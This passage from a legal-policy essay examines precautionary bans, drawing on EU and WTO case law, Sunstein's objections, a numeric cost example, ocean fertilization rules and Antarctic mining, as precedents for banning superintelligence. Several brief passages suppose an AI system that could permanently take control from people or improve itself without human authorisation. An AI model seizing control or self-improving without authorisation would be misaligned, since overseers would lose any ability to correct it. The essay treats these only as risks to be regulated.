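The EU's Court of First Instance applied these ideas in *Pfizer*, which it decided together with *Alpharma* on 11 September 2002. Farmers had for years added low doses of antibiotics to animal feed to make the animals grow faster on less food. The worry was that bacteria in the animals would become resistant and pass that resistance to bacteria that infect people, so doctors would lose a treatment. In December 1998 the Council of the EU banned four of these additives, including virginiamycin, which only Pfizer produced, and left four others on the market.

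At that time nobody had proved that the additives caused resistance in people. The court acknowledged this in its press release, which appears in Times Higher Education's *Applying precautionary principle to veterinary pharmaceuticals, CFI upholds ban on antibiotic additives* (2002). But there was evidence suggesting a link. Scientists had been warning about the practice since the 1970s, and in 1997 and 1998 the World Health Organization and other bodies recommended ending it, immediately or gradually.

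Segnana (2002), in *The Precautionary Principle*, describes how the Council disagreed with its own scientific advisers over the feed additive virginiamycin. Denmark had banned it after a government laboratory warned about resistance, although Danish doctors did not yet use that class of antibiotic and the laboratory saw no acute threat. The EU's scientific committee on animal nutrition examined the Danish data in July 1998. It found no immediate risk to public health in Denmark and said a full assessment required measuring how much resistance passed from livestock. Denmark then submitted an experiment on live rats as new evidence that resistance could be transferred. The committee replied that the experiment added nothing new, but the Council still banned the additive.

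Pfizer asked the court to suspend the ban while the case was running. According to a press release from the Court of Justice of the European Union, the court's president refused in 1999 because he could not rule out an increase in resistance, which would have very serious consequences. In the main case, Pfizer argued that the Council had pursued "zero risk" for political reasons, but the judges upheld the ban.

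The judges held that authorities can act without conclusive evidence of a risk's existence or severity. The Council did not have to wait for more research, let alone for patients to fall ill, because that would defeat the purpose of precaution. But the judges also said that a preventive measure cannot rest on "a purely hypothetical approach to the risk, founded on mere conjecture". The available data must adequately support the existence of the risk, even if they do not prove it. This requirement resembles the seabed judges' test of plausible indications, but it limits what EU authorities may do, whereas the seabed test concerns what states may not ignore.

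Nobody can prove that an additive will never do harm, so the judges excluded hypothetical risks. Otherwise, a regulator could ban every additive on conjecture alone. The judges therefore described risk as a matter of probability. The authorities decide what probability of harm is too high, taking into account how severe the harm would be and whether it could be reversed.

The scientific committee's advice did not bind the Council, because scientists are not politically responsible for deciding which risks a society should accept. But an authority that rejects such advice must give reasons "of a scientific level at least commensurate with that of the opinion in question". The Council did this partly by relying on matters the committee had analysed. Segnana approves of this arrangement because it leaves the decision to politicians and still gives judges something to check.

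Two other parts of the judgments are relevant to harm that has not happened yet. Pfizer pointed out that Danish doctors were treating the relevant infections successfully. The judges answered that resistance is "a virtually irreversible phenomenon", so the Council could protect antibiotics that doctors rarely used. In *Alpharma*, the Council had banned bacitracin zinc without any committee opinion on that product. The judges accepted this because research on related antibiotics gave the Council enough evidence.

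The Court of First Instance reviewed the ban's proportionality only lightly. Because the EU legislature has broad discretion over farming policy, the court would overturn a measure only if it was "manifestly inappropriate" to its aim. The ban also imposed a limited burden, since the drugs remained available for treating people and farmers could still use four other additives. The Council had presented the ban as an interim measure that it could reconsider after further investigation. A permanent ban on an entire technology would be harder to defend, especially before judges who examined the policy more closely.

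The ban on bacitracin zinc is the more useful precedent for banning AI systems that do not yet exist. If research on one antibiotic can support a ban on another, experiments on today's models might support a ban on a stronger one. Scientists would have to explain why the dangerous behaviour would carry over to the stronger model. That kind of inference is easier to justify between two drugs that act on bacteria in similar ways than between two AI systems of very different ability. A survey of experts would be weaker support. Druzin and colleagues cite one from 2022 in which over a third of AI researchers thought AI could cause a catastrophe at least as bad as all-out nuclear war. That is a reason to investigate the danger, but the survey reports the researchers' beliefs without the data behind them.

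In *Artegodan*, the slimming-drugs case that extended precaution beyond the environment, the same court annulled regulators' 2000 decisions against drugs they had assessed in 1996. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court of First Instance in Joined Cases T-74/00* explains that the scientific data were "strictly identical" on both occasions and that the regulators' view of acceptable risk had not changed. A regulator that has accepted a risk therefore needs some reason for changing its position.

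### Apples and asbestos

The WTO's agreement on food safety and animal and plant health makes further research a condition of acting early. Normally a country's measures must rest on sufficient scientific evidence. Under Article 5.7 it may restrict imports provisionally, if it meets four conditions:

1. The relevant scientific evidence is insufficient.
2. The country bases its measure on the pertinent information that is available.
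3. It seeks the additional information needed for a more objective assessment of the risk.
4. It reviews the measure within a reasonable period.

The European Commission argues that how long a "provisional" measure may last depends on the progress of science, with no fixed time limit. It also says that a government should not be able to excuse excessive delay in obtaining results by citing its budget or other political priorities. Without such a rule, a country could keep a provisional ban forever by not paying for the study that might end it.

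Japan failed to meet the first condition in *Japan – Apples* (2003). Japan wanted to keep out fire blight, a bacterial disease that kills apple and pear trees. American growers could export to Japan only from disease-free orchards that had a 500-metre buffer zone and three inspections a year. The United States complained to the WTO, whose panel found that ripe apples without symptoms were very unlikely to spread the disease. The panel considered the restrictions clearly disproportionate to such a small risk.

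Japan argued in the alternative that its restrictions were provisional measures under Article 5.7. The Appellate Body rejected this because scientists had studied fire blight for a long time. It held that Article 5.7 applies only when the evidence is insufficient for an adequate assessment of the risk, and that scientific uncertainty alone does not meet this test. There was plenty of evidence about apples, and it allowed such an assessment, even if Japan still doubted the answer.

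This distinction is less of an obstacle to restricting something nobody has built. A country could truthfully say that there was too little evidence for an adequate assessment. The second condition would be harder to meet, because the country would still need some pertinent information on which to base the measure. The agreement covers pests, diseases and contaminants, so it would not normally apply to AI, but states could copy its conditions into a treaty that did.

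*EC – Asbestos* (2001) concerned the general trade rules on goods, which allow measures necessary to protect human health. France had banned asbestos, and Canada, which exported it, argued that controlled use would have been enough. The Appellate Body upheld the ban. France had chosen to halt the spread of asbestos-related disease, and controlled use would not have achieved that, so it was not a genuine alternative. Whether a ban is necessary can therefore depend on how much protection a country chooses.

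The Appellate Body added that a government may rely in good faith on a minority scientific opinion if the opinion is "qualified and respected". The European Commission had taken a similar position the year before. A state's defence of a restriction on AI would therefore not fail merely because most researchers disagreed with its experts. But France hardly needed to rely on a minority opinion, because there was strong evidence that asbestos causes cancer. The ruling also allows governments to follow a minority opinion without requiring them to, so a government that preferred the majority view could cite it just as well.

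### Sunstein's objection and his exception

Cass Sunstein, an American legal scholar, thinks precaution has a more basic problem than cost. If a government must avoid every action that might cause serious harm, it must also avoid regulation that might do so. Strict testing of new medicines protects patients from dangerous drugs, but other patients die while waiting for a good drug to be approved. A country that rejects nuclear power may burn more coal. A strong precautionary principle, applied equally to all the options, forbids the activity, the ban on the activity and everything in between. Sunstein thinks people still find the principle helpful because they notice some dangers and overlook others. They often overlook a danger because it is less vivid or arises from leaving things as they are.

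He objects to the strong version, which requires a halt until someone proves safety. He accepts the weaker claim that governments need not wait for decisive evidence, and Principle 15 goes little further. The requirement of serious or irreversible damage also removes some of the conflict, since in many choices only one side carries a risk of such damage. A ban on a feed additive might cost farmers money, but that isn't comparable to permanently losing an antibiotic.

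That reply is less convincing for advanced AI, where both acting and holding back might end in disaster, as with geoengineering. A government could still prefer a ban, but it would first have to compare the two dangers.

Sunstein partly restores the case for precaution by making an exception for potentially catastrophic risks to which nobody can assign probabilities. In *Laws of Fear* (2005), he proposes an "Anti-Catastrophe Principle" for these risks. He thinks it may be reasonable to address them using maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. He still wants regulators to consider the cost of a precaution and whether it creates catastrophic risks of its own. In *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006), he also argues that when harm would be irreversible, it can be worth paying to keep options open until more is known.

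Superintelligence seems a natural candidate for this exception, but someone must first show that the worst outcome is a real possibility. Maximin ignores probabilities, so without this requirement the worst disaster anyone could imagine would determine the policy. The *Pfizer* rule against mere conjecture can exclude scenarios with no scientific support, and maximin can then help to choose among policies for those that remain.

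### The cost of delaying innovation

Daniel Castro and Michael McLaughlin, of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, argued in *Ten Ways the Precautionary Principle Undermines Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2019) that precaution does far more harm than its supporters notice. They expected it to make AI slower and more expensive to develop, raise prices and weaken national security, among other effects. They prefer an "innovation principle", under which governments would generally encourage new technologies and add safeguards where problems appear, because they think most new technologies do much good and carry modest, reversible risks.

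The argument is a useful correction because the losers from a ban are hard to identify. A patient who dies without a drug that AI would have discovered does not know about the drug and so cannot object to the ban. The European Commission's criteria require regulators to compare the long-term effects of acting and not acting, so regulators must count such losses.

But Castro and McLaughlin reason from what most technologies are like, and those who want to ban superintelligence claim that it is different. If a system could permanently take control from people, its risks would be neither modest nor reversible, and nobody could add safeguards later. The innovation principle would then give little guidance, because the record of other technologies would not help to decide whether to build this one.

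How much innovation a ban prevents depends on what it forbids. A ban on training any large model would prevent a great deal of useful work, while one limited to systems that improve themselves without human authorisation would prevent much less, provided that drafters could describe those systems accurately. The benefits of an unbuilt system are as unproven as its dangers, so a critic who dismisses the dangers as speculative cannot cite equally speculative cures as a reason to reject a ban. A worldwide ban would not put one country behind another, as a national ban would, unless some states cheated, which McGinnis thought nobody could prevent.

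A temporary ban delays most of these benefits without destroying them. The delay is still a loss, particularly for people who die in the meantime, so its length matters a great deal.

### An illustration with numbers

An example with invented figures shows how these considerations interact. Suppose banning an activity costs 2 a year in lost benefits, with future costs discounted at 3% a year. There is a 5% chance that the activity is dangerous, in which case allowing it would cause harm worth 1,000 in today's terms. A three-year study, at negligible cost, would show for certain whether it is dangerous.

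Allowing the activity has an expected cost of 5% of 1,000, which is 50. A permanent ban costs 2 a year, which is worth 2 ÷ 0.03, or about 67, today. A ban that lasts only until the study reports, in three years, costs about 5.7. There is a 5% chance that the study finds danger and the ban has to continue forever, which would cost about another 61 in today's terms. Five per cent of 61 is about 3, so the expected total is about 9.

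Now suppose the chance of danger is only 0.1%, with everything else unchanged.

| Policy | Expected cost if the chance of danger is 5% | Expected cost if the chance of danger is 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| Allow the activity | 50 | 1 |
| Ban it permanently | about 67 | about 67 |
| Ban it until the study reports | about 9 | about 6 |

At a probability of 5%, the temporary ban is easily the best policy, and the permanent ban is worse than doing nothing. At 0.1%, allowing the activity is best. The temporary ban becomes worthwhile at about 0.6%.

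The answer also depends on the cost of the ban, as Castro and McLaughlin would expect. If the ban cost 20 a year instead of 2, the first three years alone would cost about 57, and allowing the activity would be better even at a 5% chance of danger. A court applying proportionality would also ask about the milder option of allowing the activity during the study and banning it later if necessary. At the original cost of 2 a year, this would be better than the temporary ban if a dangerous activity had less than about a 12% chance of doing its harm within the three years. The case for banning first therefore needs evidence about how soon the harm could occur, as well as how bad it would be.

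Without a probability of harm, a government cannot compare expected costs. It may still be able to judge whether the probability is above or below 0.6%, which is easier than estimating it exactly. If it cannot, it might turn to maximin and compare the worst outcomes, which are a loss of 1,000 if the activity is allowed and about 67 under either ban. Maximin rules out allowing the activity but ranks the two bans equally. The temporary ban is still better, because it costs only about 6 if the activity turns out to be safe. The weakness of maximin is that it would also justify a ban costing 29 a year, or about 967 in total, to avoid a loss of 1,000 that might be extremely unlikely.

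A less reliable study would make waiting less valuable but still worthwhile. If the study missed a real danger one time in five, the expected loss under the temporary ban would be about 18 at a 5% chance of danger, still far less than 50.

If no study could settle the matter, a ban until the study reports would never end, so it would have to be justified as a permanent ban. At a 5% chance of danger, that means comparing 67 with 50, so allowing the activity is the better choice unless the chance exceeds about 6.7%. Without a probability, the permanent ban would be the maximin choice. Superintelligence might be such a case if the only conclusive test were to build it. Supporters of a temporary ban would then have to say what evidence from weaker systems, or what advance in the theory of controlling them, would be enough to justify lifting it.

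## Banning use while allowing research: ocean fertilization

A temporary ban may last forever if it also stops the research that could justify lifting it. States tried to avoid this when they restricted ocean fertilization. Since 2008, they have agreed that nobody should fertilize the ocean except for legitimate scientific research, which governments may approve case by case.

### What people planned and what they feared

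In large parts of the ocean, a shortage of iron limits the growth of phytoplankton, the microscopic plants at the bottom of the marine food chain. Adding iron makes them multiply and take up carbon dioxide. Carbon that sinks deep enough can stay out of the atmosphere for hundreds of years, but much of what the plankton absorb returns when they decompose, according to Roberts, Visioni and colleagues in *Climate engineering would alter the oceans, reshaping marine life*. They also warn that a bloom in one place may use up nutrients that currents would otherwise carry to productive fishing grounds. Others feared toxic algae. Terra Daily's 2007 news report *World body warns over ocean fertilisation to fix climate change* mentions the risk of runaway growth depriving large areas of oxygen.

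By then scientists had carried out only about a dozen iron experiments at sea, beginning in 1993 and using at most a few tonnes of iron each. Nobody had fertilized an area large enough to affect the climate. But the American company Planktos planned to spread up to 100 tonnes of iron over some 10,000 square kilometres of the Pacific near the Galápagos Islands, and hoped to sell carbon credits for doing so. States therefore had to respond to the company's plan with little evidence about what would happen if it went ahead.

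### From a statement of concern to a research exception

The rules came mainly from two treaties on dumping waste at sea, the London Convention of 1972 and the stricter London Protocol of 1996, which is meant to replace it. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN's shipping agency, hosts their meetings. In June 2007 the treaties' scientific advisers issued a "statement of concern" about large-scale fertilization, and the member governments endorsed it in November. IMO's *Ocean Fertilization under the LC/LP* records that they urged states to use "the utmost caution" and considered large-scale operations "currently not justified". Each state could still consider proposals case by case. The UN General Assembly welcomed this position in December and, in the same resolution, encouraged states to support further study of iron fertilization.

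The parties to the Convention on Biological Diversity were stricter. In May 2008 they asked governments to prevent fertilization until there was an adequate scientific basis for it and a global system to control it. They exempted small scientific studies in coastal waters, provided that nobody used them to sell carbon offsets.

In October 2008 the parties to the dumping treaties adopted resolution LC-LP.1, which had to deal with a gap in the definition of dumping. Under both treaties, someone who places material in the sea for a purpose other than disposal is not dumping it, unless the placement is contrary to the treaty's aims. A company could therefore say that it was using its iron, not throwing it away. The parties closed the gap by agreeing how to read the existing rule:

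1. Placing material in the sea escapes the rules on dumping only if it is consistent with the treaties' aims.
2. "Given the present state of knowledge", fertilization for anything other than legitimate scientific research is contrary to those aims.
3. Such fertilization therefore does not escape the rules, and governments should not allow it.

Step 2 depends on what people knew in 2008, not on proof that fertilization is harmful, so reassuring research results would weaken the reason for the ban. But the parties did not specify how much knowledge would be enough to lift it, so a state that opposes fertilization can always say that more research is needed.

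Governments also needed a way to tell real research from a commercial project that merely took measurements, and IMO's *Resolution LC-LP.2(2010) on the Assessment Framework for Scientific Research Involving Ocean Fertilization* (2010) supplied one. A government first checks whether a proposal has proper scientific attributes, such as a question worth answering and methods that other scientists can review. An environmental assessment then covers the site, likely exposure of marine life, possible effects and plans for managing risk. Next, the government decides whether the project is legitimate research and consistent with the treaties' aims. If the risks or uncertainties are unacceptably high, it should reject the proposal or ask for changes. If the project goes ahead, the government uses the monitoring results to check the predictions and improve later decisions.

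Two weeks later, in Nagoya, the parties to the biodiversity convention extended their position to all climate-related geoengineering that might affect biodiversity. They again invited governments to prevent it until it had an adequate scientific basis and its risks had been properly considered. The exception now covered small studies in a "controlled setting", but only if they were justified by the need for specific data and their effects were assessed beforehand.

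None of these texts is binding by itself. The dumping treaties' Intersessional Technical Working Group on Ocean Fertilization called LC-LP.1 a "non-binding resolution", and the Nagoya decision only "invites" governments to act. But the treaties do bind their parties, and the Protocol obliges them to apply a precautionary approach. A state that approved a commercial project would have to explain why it departed from the parties' agreed reading of the definition of dumping.

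Freestone and Rayfuse (2008) argued in *Ocean iron fertilization and international law* that selling fertilization was inconsistent with existing international law until independent, peer-reviewed research showed that it worked and that its benefits outweighed the risks to the sea. Their view places the burden of proof on those who want to fertilize. This is closer to the World Charter for Nature than to Principle 15, which does not assign that burden.

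### The 2013 amendment

In October 2013 the parties to the London Protocol agreed to make this policy legally binding. IMO's *Resolution LP.4(8) on the Amendment to the London Protocol* (2013) contains a new Article 6bis and two annexes. Under the article, parties "shall not allow" anyone to place matter in the sea from ships, aircraft or platforms for a marine geoengineering activity listed in Annex 4, unless the entry for that activity allows permits.

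The amendment defines marine geoengineering as a deliberate intervention in the sea that is meant to manipulate natural processes and "has the potential to result in deleterious effects", so nobody has to show that those effects are likely. Annex 4 so far lists only ocean fertilization, defined as activity whose "principal intention" is to stimulate the growth of plankton and other producers at the base of the food chain. The annex excludes conventional fish farming and artificial reefs, and allows permits only for legitimate scientific research.

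Annex 5 sets out how a government must assess an application. The applicant has to explain why other methods could not answer the same questions, submit the plan to scientific review and commit to publishing the results. Nobody may profit directly from the experiment, although scientists may be paid and may later earn money from a patent. The government must consult those with an interest, and should seek consent from countries in the region that the project might affect. It also needs an "impact hypothesis", a short statement of the expected consequences. If monitoring shows that the hypothesis was wrong, the work may have to stop.

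The rule on missing information is stricter than Principle 15. If a government lacks adequate information to determine an activity's likely effects, the activity "shall not be considered further". Scientists can still do research into unknown effects, because the applicant only has to predict the effects of the experiment itself. A team could have enough evidence about a patch of 100 square kilometres to satisfy the rule without anyone knowing what would happen if a company fertilized half the Southern Ocean.

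States can add more techniques to Annex 4. In the amendment's text, listing a technique brings it under the new prohibition, and its entry sets out whether any version of it can get a permit. Article 6bis does not prohibit unlisted techniques, although the Protocol's older rules on dumping may still apply. IMO's *Marine geoengineering* describes the annex differently, as a "positive list" of methods, of which only those "proven safe" may go ahead.

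Thirteen years later, the amendment is not in force. It takes effect sixty days after two thirds of the Protocol's parties have accepted it (Leary 2014). The Protocol has more than 50 parties, so at least 34 must accept. In June 2026 the Dutch Treaty Database's *Amendment to the 1996 Protocol* listed nine acceptances, from the United Kingdom, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway, Estonia, Germany, Australia, Denmark and Croatia. Once in force, the amendment will bind only the states that accept it. The United States is a party to the 1972 Convention but has not joined the Protocol. For now, the 2008 and 2010 resolutions still apply.

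Governments may still support the amendment despite the delay. In 2025 the parties drew up a plan to increase acceptances, and any of them could follow the earlier policy at home without accepting the amendment. But for thirteen years, the world's most detailed ban on an unproven climate technology has depended on voluntary restraint and national laws against dumping.

### Two releases of iron

The first test of the rules came within three months of LC-LP.1. In January 2009 the German research ship *Polarstern* was on its way to the Southern Ocean for LOHAFEX, an experiment by German and Indian scientists. Campaigners objected that it would violate the biodiversity convention's 2008 decision, which Germany had helped to negotiate as host. The convention's exception covered only coastal waters, and the site was far out at sea. Germany's environment ministry wanted the experiment stopped. The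 research ministry told the scientists to wait while it obtained independent assessments, then let them proceed.

The scientists fertilized a patch of about 300 square kilometres with two doses of roughly two tonnes of iron each, and observed it for 39 days. The plankton grew, but little extra carbon sank. The water contained too little silicon for diatoms, glassy-shelled phytoplankton that often sink well, and small crustaceans ate much of what grew. Fertilization therefore seemed less promising in waters of this kind, which cover much of the Southern Ocean. A research exception is supposed to produce such evidence, but the biodiversity convention's exception, read literally, did not allow the experiment.

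In July 2012 the Haida Salmon Restoration Corporation released about 100 tonnes of iron sulphate, around five times as much as LOHAFEX had used, into the Pacific west of the Canadian islands of Haida Gwaii. The village of Old Massett had provided about 2.5 million Canadian dollars, hoping to revive its salmon fishery and earn money from carbon credits. Russ George, who had previously run Planktos, was one of the project's leaders. Satellite images showed a bloom covering up to 10,000 square kilometres, though scientists could not say how much of it the iron had caused.

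The public learned of the release in October, and the parties to the dumping treaties soon expressed "grave concern". Canadian officials said they had not approved it and opened an investigation. In March 2013 they searched the company's offices, but the investigation does not appear to have led to a prosecution. Pink salmon returned in large numbers that year, and supporters credited the iron. But salmon numbers vary greatly from year to year, and without a proper comparison nobody could tell whether the iron had helped.

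The Haida Gwaii release shows that the international rules could not stop a determined company, because they depended on national authorities hearing about the project in time and being willing to enforce their own laws. The rules may still have discouraged later attempts. They gave other governments an agreed standard for condemning the release, and no company has since attempted anything similar on that scale. That could also have other causes, such as the bad publicity and the lack of buyers for the credits.

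The 2013 definition would have covered the release whether the company's real aim was to store carbon or to feed fish, because both involved deliberately stimulating plankton growth. If the definition had covered only climate projects, the company could have claimed an exemption by describing the release only as a salmon project.

### Other marine techniques and reflecting sunlight

The parties to the dumping treaties next had to decide whether to extend the rules to other techniques, and in 2022 they chose four for priority evaluation. Two remove carbon dioxide, one by adding alkaline substances so that seawater absorbs more of the gas (alkalinity enhancement) and the other by sinking seaweed or crop waste in the deep ocean. The other two reflect sunlight by brightening either the clouds over the sea or the sea's surface. In 2023 the parties agreed that all four might have widespread, long-lasting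 or severe effects. According to IMO's *Marine geoengineering* (2023), they said that activities other than legitimate scientific research "should be deferred".

The parties have not yet added any of the four to Annex 4. A draft resolution for their 2024 meeting would have listed certain carbon dioxide removal techniques. Ocean Visions, an organisation that promotes ocean-based climate solutions, urged governments not to act on it in its *Statement on Proposed Marine Geoengineering Resolution* (2024) and warned of a "direct negative impact" on growing work in the field. In 2025 the parties were still identifying options for listing.

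The parties have made more progress on research. At a meeting from 5 to 9 October 2026, they adopted assessment frameworks for fertilization, alkalinity enhancement and biomass sinking, according to PortNews' *IMO adopts assessment frameworks for three marine geoengineering methods* (2026). Governments can use them to decide whether a project is legitimate research and whether its risks are acceptable, and can revisit an assessment as they learn more. The parties said more research was needed before they could consider anything beyond research. The frameworks do not give general permission for commercial projects, as La Prensa's *OMI establece nuevas reglas para evaluar proyectos de geoingeniería marina* (2026) notes. Scientific advisers had also been drafting a framework for making the sea more reflective, but it was not among the three adopted.

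Reflecting sunlight is more contentious, whether people do it at sea or by spraying particles into the upper atmosphere. Roberts and colleagues compare it to a sunshade. It could cool the planet within years, but it would only mask the effects of accumulating carbon dioxide. In 2022 a group of academics began campaigning for an international non-use agreement on solar geoengineering, under which governments would prohibit outdoor experiments as well as deployment and deny the technology public funding and patents. Other scientists responded with open letters supporting research, arguing that future governments may have to choose between dangerous warming and a technology that nobody has studied.

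Opponents of outdoor trials may object to a trial even if it is physically safe. A Harvard team wanted to release a few kilograms of particles from a balloon, a trivial quantity, but opponents including the Saami Council, which represents the indigenous people of northern Scandinavia, objected to the direction of the research. Harvard cancelled the project in 2024 without releasing any particles. Opponents argue that experiments attract money and build expertise and expectations, which make deployment more likely, and that the prospect of a quick remedy reduces pressure to cut emissions. If they are right, a research exception can undermine the ban it belongs to. Experiments at sea raise the same worry, but the parties to the dumping treaties evidently thought that assessment and a ban on profiting from the experiments could contain the risk.

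Neither governments nor the International Court of Justice has settled the dispute. In 2024 Switzerland proposed that the UN Environment Assembly set up an expert group on solar geoengineering, but withdrew the proposal when states could not agree on its terms. The court's 2025 climate opinion does not mention geoengineering by name.

### Did the rules hold back the research they allowed?

Scientists complained about the restrictions almost at once. *Ocean Fertilization policy on stage at the United Nations General*, a mailing-list post in favour of more experiments, reports that an expert group of the UN's Intergovernmental Oceanographic Commission criticised the limits on research in the biodiversity convention's 2008 decision. The limit to coastal waters was particularly hard to defend. Coastal water usually contains plenty of iron, so an experiment there reveals little about the open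 ocean, where a shortage of iron limits plankton growth. An exception only for coastal waters therefore allows research in principle but rules out most of the research that would be useful.

Events since then give critics some support. LOHAFEX seems to have been the last scientific iron experiment at sea for many years, so governments learned little more about the question on which they had made the ban depend. People working on other techniques now make a similar complaint. *Ocean alkalinity enhancement* (Oschlies 2026) calls the lack of field-scale experiments the most critical bottleneck for that method. Waiting may also do harm. *Geoengineering*, a chapter of the United Nations' world ocean assessment, cites scenarios consistent with the Paris Agreement in which people remove 7 to 9 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year by 2050, compared with about 2 billion now.

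The ban on profit may also discourage research. A company could pay for a trial by selling credits for the carbon it removed, but the sale would count under Annex 5 as a gain arising directly from the experiment. The parties have not agreed on how strictly to read this, and the IMO *Statement on Marine Geoengineering* they issued in 2025 lists the question among their unfinished work.

Supporters of the rules reply that research was allowed all along. The LOHAFEX scientists got permission, and the assessment framework gave later teams a way to answer objections before they sailed. LOHAFEX's disappointing results may have reduced interest in iron more than any resolution did. The rules also haven't stopped work on marine geoengineering as a whole. OSPAR's *Feeder Report 2026* (2026) counts 147 projects worldwide, though most of the field is still at the conceptual or experimental stage. Supporters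 can also point to Haida Gwaii, where the company released far more iron than the scientists had and people learned less from it.

An expert group of the European Marine Board, a network of research organisations, wants safeguards in place before ocean carbon removal expands, including reliable ways to check how much carbon a method removes and what else it does to the sea, according to SciTechDaily's *Scientists Warn Ocean Carbon Removal Could Backfire Without Better Oversight* (2025). Without such checks, a company could sell credits for carbon that soon returned to the air. Friends of the Earth's *Report Warns of Escalating Marine Geoengineering Experiments* describes open-ocean trials as extremely risky in their own right and urges governments to uphold precaution.

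The reply is convincing about the London rules but not about the coastal limit. Requiring scientists to publish their data and submit to review takes time but makes the results more useful. Restricting them to waters where the relevant effect hardly occurs prevents learning without making the sea much safer. How much research the rules prevented overall is harder to say, because uncertainty about permits, public hostility and the discouraging evidence from LOHAFEX all discouraged it. A recent report from the US National Academies finds that carbon removal at sea needs both further research and stronger governance, according to Columbia Climate School's *New Report* (2026).

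### How the design works

The London rules begin by defining an activity, so a regulator can tell whether someone is putting iron into the sea to make plankton grow, without first deciding whether the project is dangerous. The definition was easy to write because people had already fertilized the ocean on a small scale. It also depends partly on intention, so a company might try to describe its project as fish farming.

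The research exception lets governments find out whether the ban was a mistake. It works for iron because a small experiment has mostly small and temporary effects, so scientists can learn something before anyone takes the full risk. The limits on permitted research also have to suit the science, as the dispute over coastal waters showed. A similar exception might not work for AI, where the experiment itself could create the dangerous system.

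Because experiments are assessed case by case, the drafters did not have to decide in advance which ones were safe. They specified what each assessment must consider and left the decision to the authorities who receive the application. But national authorities may apply the same framework differently, and a company can look for a lenient authority. Annex 5 encourages governments to consider advice from independent international experts but does not require them to follow it.

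The 2013 amendment lists techniques in Annex 4, which would let states prohibit a new technique by adding it to the list instead of negotiating another treaty. They did not have to guess in 2013 which techniques inventors would propose later. Under the Protocol, two thirds of the parties voting can amend an annex, and after 100 days the change binds every party that has not objected. But states can use this quicker procedure for Annex 4 only once the 2013 amendment is in force, and the amendment still needs at least 25 more acceptances.

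## Banning mining before it began: Antarctica and the deep seabed

Antarctica and the deep seabed are the closest precedents for banning an industry that does not exist. Nobody had mined either commercially when states first tried to prevent it, and nobody has since. Scientists, by contrast, had already fertilized small patches of ocean before governments restricted the practice. Governments agreed to ban Antarctic mining in 1991, and the ban has held. They have argued about seabed mining since 1969, and one company hopes to have permission to start by early 2027.

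### Two designs for Antarctica

The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 reserved the continent for peaceful purposes and science but did not mention minerals. Seven countries claim parts of Antarctica: Argentina, Australia, Britain, Chile, France, New Zealand and Norway. Most other countries do not recognise these claims, and the treaty leaves the dispute unresolved. Mining would have revived the dispute, because a company needs to know who can grant a licence and collect royalties. In 1977 the treaty's consultative parties, the countries whose research in Antarctica earns them a vote, urged their nationals not to explore for or extract minerals while governments worked on rules.

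Those rules became the Convention on the Regulation of Antarctic Mineral Resource Activities. Negotiators adopted it in June 1988 after six years of talks. Article 4 bars any mineral activity unless there is enough information to judge its possible effects. Governments must also conclude that the activity would not significantly harm air, water, wildlife or climate, that safe technology exists, and that operators could respond effectively to an accident. The World Charter for Nature also treats a lack of knowledge as a reason not to start an activity, but Principle 15 does not.

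The Madrid Protocol, signed on 4 October 1991, is simpler than the 1988 convention. Article 7 reads: "Any activity relating to mineral resources, other than scientific research, shall be prohibited." The ban applies regardless of what anyone knows about an activity's effects. A company with perfect data and a flawless safety record could have applied for a permit under the convention, but no such permit exists under the Protocol.

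In practice, the 1988 convention was closer to a mining ban than it sounds, because it required consensus before any area could open for exploration. A single objecting member of its commission could have kept the whole continent closed. But companies could have started prospecting without the commission's permission, and governments would have set up a permanent organisation to handle mining applications. Opponents thought this would lead people to expect mining eventually.

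### Why states changed course in three years

The 1988 convention could enter into force only after ratification by 16 of the states that negotiated it, in effect including all seven countries with territorial claims. Any one of those seven could therefore block it. Australia announced in May 1989 that it would not sign, and France soon joined it in proposing a complete ban on mining. Nineteen states signed the convention, but none ratified it.

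Two accidents had strengthened the opposition. In January 1989 the *Bahía Paraíso*, an Argentine supply ship, ran aground off the Antarctic Peninsula and leaked about 600,000 litres of diesel. Two months later the tanker *Exxon Valdez* spilled tens of thousands of tonnes of crude oil in Alaska. Neither accident involved mining, so neither was direct evidence of its effects. But they showed how badly people coped with spilled oil in cold, remote water, and the convention required operators to be able to respond to accidents. Vivid pictures of the spills appeared while Jacques Cousteau, the French oceanographer and film-maker, was collecting signatures against the convention.

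Sovereignty also mattered. Paul Keating, Australia's treasurer, was an early critic of the convention within his government. He objected, among other things, that Australia would lose control and potential royalties in territory it claims. A ban avoided the question of who should receive the royalties. It also weakened the complaint by Malaysia and other developing countries at the UN that a small group of states was preparing to divide the continent's wealth among themselves.

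Governments also lost little by banning mining. Nobody had found a deposit in Antarctica worth mining, most of the rock lies under thick ice, and oil prices had collapsed in 1986. Britain, Japan and the United States had defended the 1988 convention, and Britain had passed a law to implement it, but when they accepted the ban they had no mines to close or investors to compensate.

Precaution partly explains why states abandoned the 1988 convention for something stricter. Concern about damage that nobody could reliably predict shaped Article 4 of the convention and made the Australian and French position respectable. But the convention was already strongly precautionary, so precaution alone cannot explain the change. Australia and France had the power to block the convention, and the lack of valuable deposits made the alternative easy to accept. The Protocol designates Antarctica as "a natural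 reserve, devoted to peace and science" and does not use the word "precaution". That designation is a judgment about what the continent is for, and better data about the effects of drilling would not refute it.

### The ban does not expire in 2048

The Protocol that bans mining in Antarctica has no expiry date, although many people believe the ban ends in 2048. The Protocol entered into force on 14 January 1998, and once fifty years have passed, any consultative party may ask for a conference to review how it is working. If no party asks, the ban continues unchanged.

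Article 25 makes the ban hard to lift. Before 2048, every consultative party would have to agree. After a request for a review conference, the requirements would be as follows:

1. A majority of the parties must adopt the change, including three quarters of the 26 states that were consultative parties in 1991.
2. Three quarters of the current consultative parties must then ratify it, including all 26 of the original ones.
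3. A binding legal regime for Antarctic mining must be in force, with an agreed way of deciding whether any mining is acceptable and on what conditions.

Any one of the 26 could therefore still prevent the change from taking effect. Under the third requirement, governments would also have to negotiate something like the convention they abandoned in 1989.

A party may leave the Protocol only if a conference adopts a change that has not entered into force within three years. Its withdrawal takes effect two years after it gives notice. The United States insisted on this clause in 1991 because it did not want another country's veto to bind it forever. A state that used the clause would be free of the ban in about 2053 at the earliest, and only after most of the parties had voted to change the Protocol.

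### The seabed moratorium of 1969

The deep seabed had no territorial claimants, but people knew how to find minerals there. A British expedition had dredged up mineral nodules in 1873. By the 1960s mining companies were interested, and developing countries feared that the few states with the technology would take all the minerals.

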